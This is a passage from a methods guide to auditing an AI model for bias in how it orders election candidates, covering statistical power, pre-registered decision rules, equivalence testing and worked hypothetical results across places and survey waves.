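The effect will probably vary from question to question. If ω is 15 points, the detectable difference rises to 10.5 points with three waves and 15.5 with one. Extra repeats can't bring it below 6.6 points, because they reduce only the σ² part of the formula.

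Because answers to the same question resemble each other, the auditor averages them and compares the 40 averages, as Miller recommends. Forty groups is slightly low for the usual clustered standard errors. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 and notes that with only 11 to 20, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate can have a real rate of 8% to 12%. The auditor could reasonably use a paired randomisation test on the question averages instead.

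For comparison, de la Fuente and colleagues had only 15 English answers to ordinary voters' questions for each model in each state. With so few answers, they could reliably detect a difference between two states only if it were around 50 points or more. They reasonably describe differences between states as indicative only.

### What each comparison isolates

| Contrast | Factor it isolates | Rival explanation it leaves open |
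|---|---|---|
| Adams's rate against the baseline, memory off | The assistant's overall ordering of the candidates | Alphabetical order, incumbency or one-sided web pages |
| One place against the other three, same wave | Location | An A/B test that includes more of one place's accounts |
| One account against another, same place and wave | Hidden differences between accounts | Chance, since each account gives only 40 answers per wave |
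| One wave against another, same place | Time | News and model updates, which can arrive together |
| Memory on against memory off, in the city | The stored note about the voter's party | Having any memory at all, including of the audit's earlier questions |

An outside auditor will find it hard to rule out A/B tests. Wang and colleagues compared three ChatGPT accounts on the same plan and got benchmark accuracies of 90.7%, 93.8% and 93.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). That is mildly reassuring, but an A/B test of election answers might not affect benchmark accuracy.

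The memory contrast is the weakest, because the memory-on puppets' accounts may also store the election questions already asked. Resetting memory may not help, since it might delete the note, and de la Fuente and colleagues couldn't rule out carry-over even after using Meta AI's reset command between prompts. Adding five city accounts with a harmless note, like Hagar's houseplant, would at least show whether the party note affects answers more than a harmless one does. These accounts would add 200 answers to each wave, which would then take exactly 24 hours and leave no time for stops.

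### Decisions made in advance

The auditor publishes a plan before the first wave. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this because model answers are so easy to collect that researchers can keep making comparisons until one looks interesting. The plan should list the six comparisons that share a correction for multiple testing: Adams against the baseline, each of the four places against the other three, and memory on against memory off. Comparisons within single waves are secondary and get their own correction.

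The primary measure is Adams's first-mention rate, the percentage of questions for which the answer names Adams before the other two. A secondary measure is how often the assistant names Cole at all. An auditor more worried about omissions could make this the primary measure with the same budget.

The baseline is that each candidate comes first equally often, on the same principle as rotating names on a ballot.

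An answer that names nobody counts as one in which Adams didn't come first. If 4% of answers name nobody, the expected rate for each candidate is a third of 96%, or 32%. A refusal that goes on to name candidates counts like any other answer. The audit therefore doesn't have to decide which evasive answers are refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* calls for better methods for making that decision. Published audits have often dropped refusals. Damião and colleagues excluded queries that led to them, and Wang and colleagues collected them but didn't score them. This made little difference for Wang and colleagues, who could score 99.9% of responses, but it could matter a lot in an election audit.

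The smallest difference of interest is ten points. If 100,000 voters ask the assistant about the race, a ten-point difference means 10,000 more of them see Adams first. If coming first wins two extra votes per 100 people, Adams gains 200 votes, which could decide a very close race. A stricter auditor might choose five points, which would require asking more questions.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for this choice use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. That is a poor rule for an audit, because collecting less data would let a company dismiss larger gaps. A company that paid for only 50 answers per place could call a gap of nearly 30 points negligible.

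The decision rule follows the four outcomes that Lakens describes:

| 95% interval excludes zero | 90% interval lies within ±10 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | There is a difference |
| Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is smaller than ten points |
| No | Yes | Any difference is smaller than ten points |
| No | No | Undetermined |

A claimed difference must also remain statistically significant after Holm's correction. To claim a gap larger than ten points, the auditor needs the whole 95% interval to lie beyond ten points.

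Before using the rule, the auditor should test the analysis on a planted difference, for example by moving Adams to the front of an extra 10% of one place's pilot answers. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their medical rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect small ones. It estimated a planted 0.10 at 0.08, with an interval that included zero.

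### A stable gap everywhere

Suppose the assistant names Adams first at these illustrative rates:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 54% | 56% | 55% |
| Suburb | 56% | 53% | 54% |
| Town | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| County | 53% | 55% | 56% |

The average is about 55%, or 23 points above the expected 32%. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the excess runs from 14 to 32 points, which is entirely above ten. The interval is this wide despite 2,400 answers because they come from only 40 questions.

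The result for each location is within a point of the average of the other three, with a 90% interval of about four points on either side. Any difference due to location is therefore smaller than ten points.

The strongest claim the auditor can make is that, in these three waves, when voters with memory off asked neutral questions like these, the assistant named Adams first at least 14 percentage points more often than equal treatment would predict. The auditor can add that this was true in all four places, and that any differences between them were too small to matter under the plan.

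The auditor can't claim that the assistant favours Adams's politics, because Adams is also the incumbent and first in the alphabet. Checking who comes second wouldn't help, since Baker is both second in the alphabet and the main challenger. The auditor would need other races in which the incumbent's name comes late in the alphabet, and should include some from the first wave.

The claim also depends on the baseline. If the plan had used polls as the baseline and Adams had polled at 45%, the excess would have been about 12 points, with an interval from 3 to 20. The auditor could then have claimed an excess, but not one of more than ten points.

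### A gap in one place in one wave

Now suppose every rate is about 55% except in the county in the second wave, where it is 40%. The county's rate is 15 points below that of the other three places in that wave, with a 95% interval from 7 to 23 points. The gap remains clearly significant after correction for 12 tests, one for each combination of place and wave.

Over all three waves, the county is only five points lower than the other places. That difference has a p-value of about 0.03, which is not significant after Holm's correction for the six main comparisons. Its 90% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points lower, so the auditor can rule out an average difference of ten points.

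The audit shows at most that the assistant named Adams first less often in the county than elsewhere during the second wave. The auditor didn't find this gap in the other two waves. A headline that the assistant "hides Adams from rural voters" would be wrong, because the audit covered only one rural county and the gap didn't last.

Statewide news and a model update for all users are unlikely causes, because either would also have affected the accounts in other places, which asked the same questions at the same times. The auditor should look at the five county accounts separately. If three stayed at 55% and two fell to about 17%, the average would still be 40%, and an A/B test would be a better explanation than location. If all five fell, a local news story or a change in how the assistant handles that location is more likely. The location checks should show whether the puppets still appeared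 to be in the county.

Metaxa and Engler recorded a brief rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, so short-lived changes do happen in real products. Because the waves were four weeks apart, the county gap could have lasted anywhere from a day to nearly eight weeks. An extra wave in the county the next day would help show whether the gap was brief, as long as the auditor reports that wave separately as unplanned.

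### No significant gap and a wide interval

Finally, suppose the note about the voter's party raises Adams's first-mention rate in the city by five points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 14 and a 90% interval from −2 to 12. The 95% interval includes zero and the 90% interval includes ten, so the verdict is undetermined.

The interval is wide because the note affects some questions much more than others, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

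At most, the auditor can report that they didn't detect an effect of memory and couldn't rule out a ten-point effect. Reporting that "memory makes no difference" would be false. Vohra and Ravikiran word this kind of result well, reporting that a ranking penalty of the size they were looking for was "neither detected nor excluded" in lending and medical triage.

Raising the margin from 10 points to 13 after seeing the interval would not let the auditor declare the two settings equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins taken from the data as exclusion bounds, not as evidence of equivalence. The auditor can report that the data exclude an increase of more than about 12 points, but can't conclude that any increase is negligible, because the plan set that limit at 10.

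Adding questions would be the most efficient remedy. If memory has no effect on average, the auditor would need about 63 questions with 15 answers each, or 945 answers per memory setting, for an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point effect. With only the original 40 questions, the auditor would need about 3,000 answers per setting for the same chance.

Vohra and Ravikiran extended their hiring test after an inconclusive first result. The extra data let them rule out a penalty of the size they had fixed beforehand, and they reported the extension separately from the planned tests. An election auditor has less time, because after election day the assistant may name the winner first. After the second wave, the auditor should therefore check how much the effect varies between questions, without looking at its average, and add questions to the last wave if necessary.
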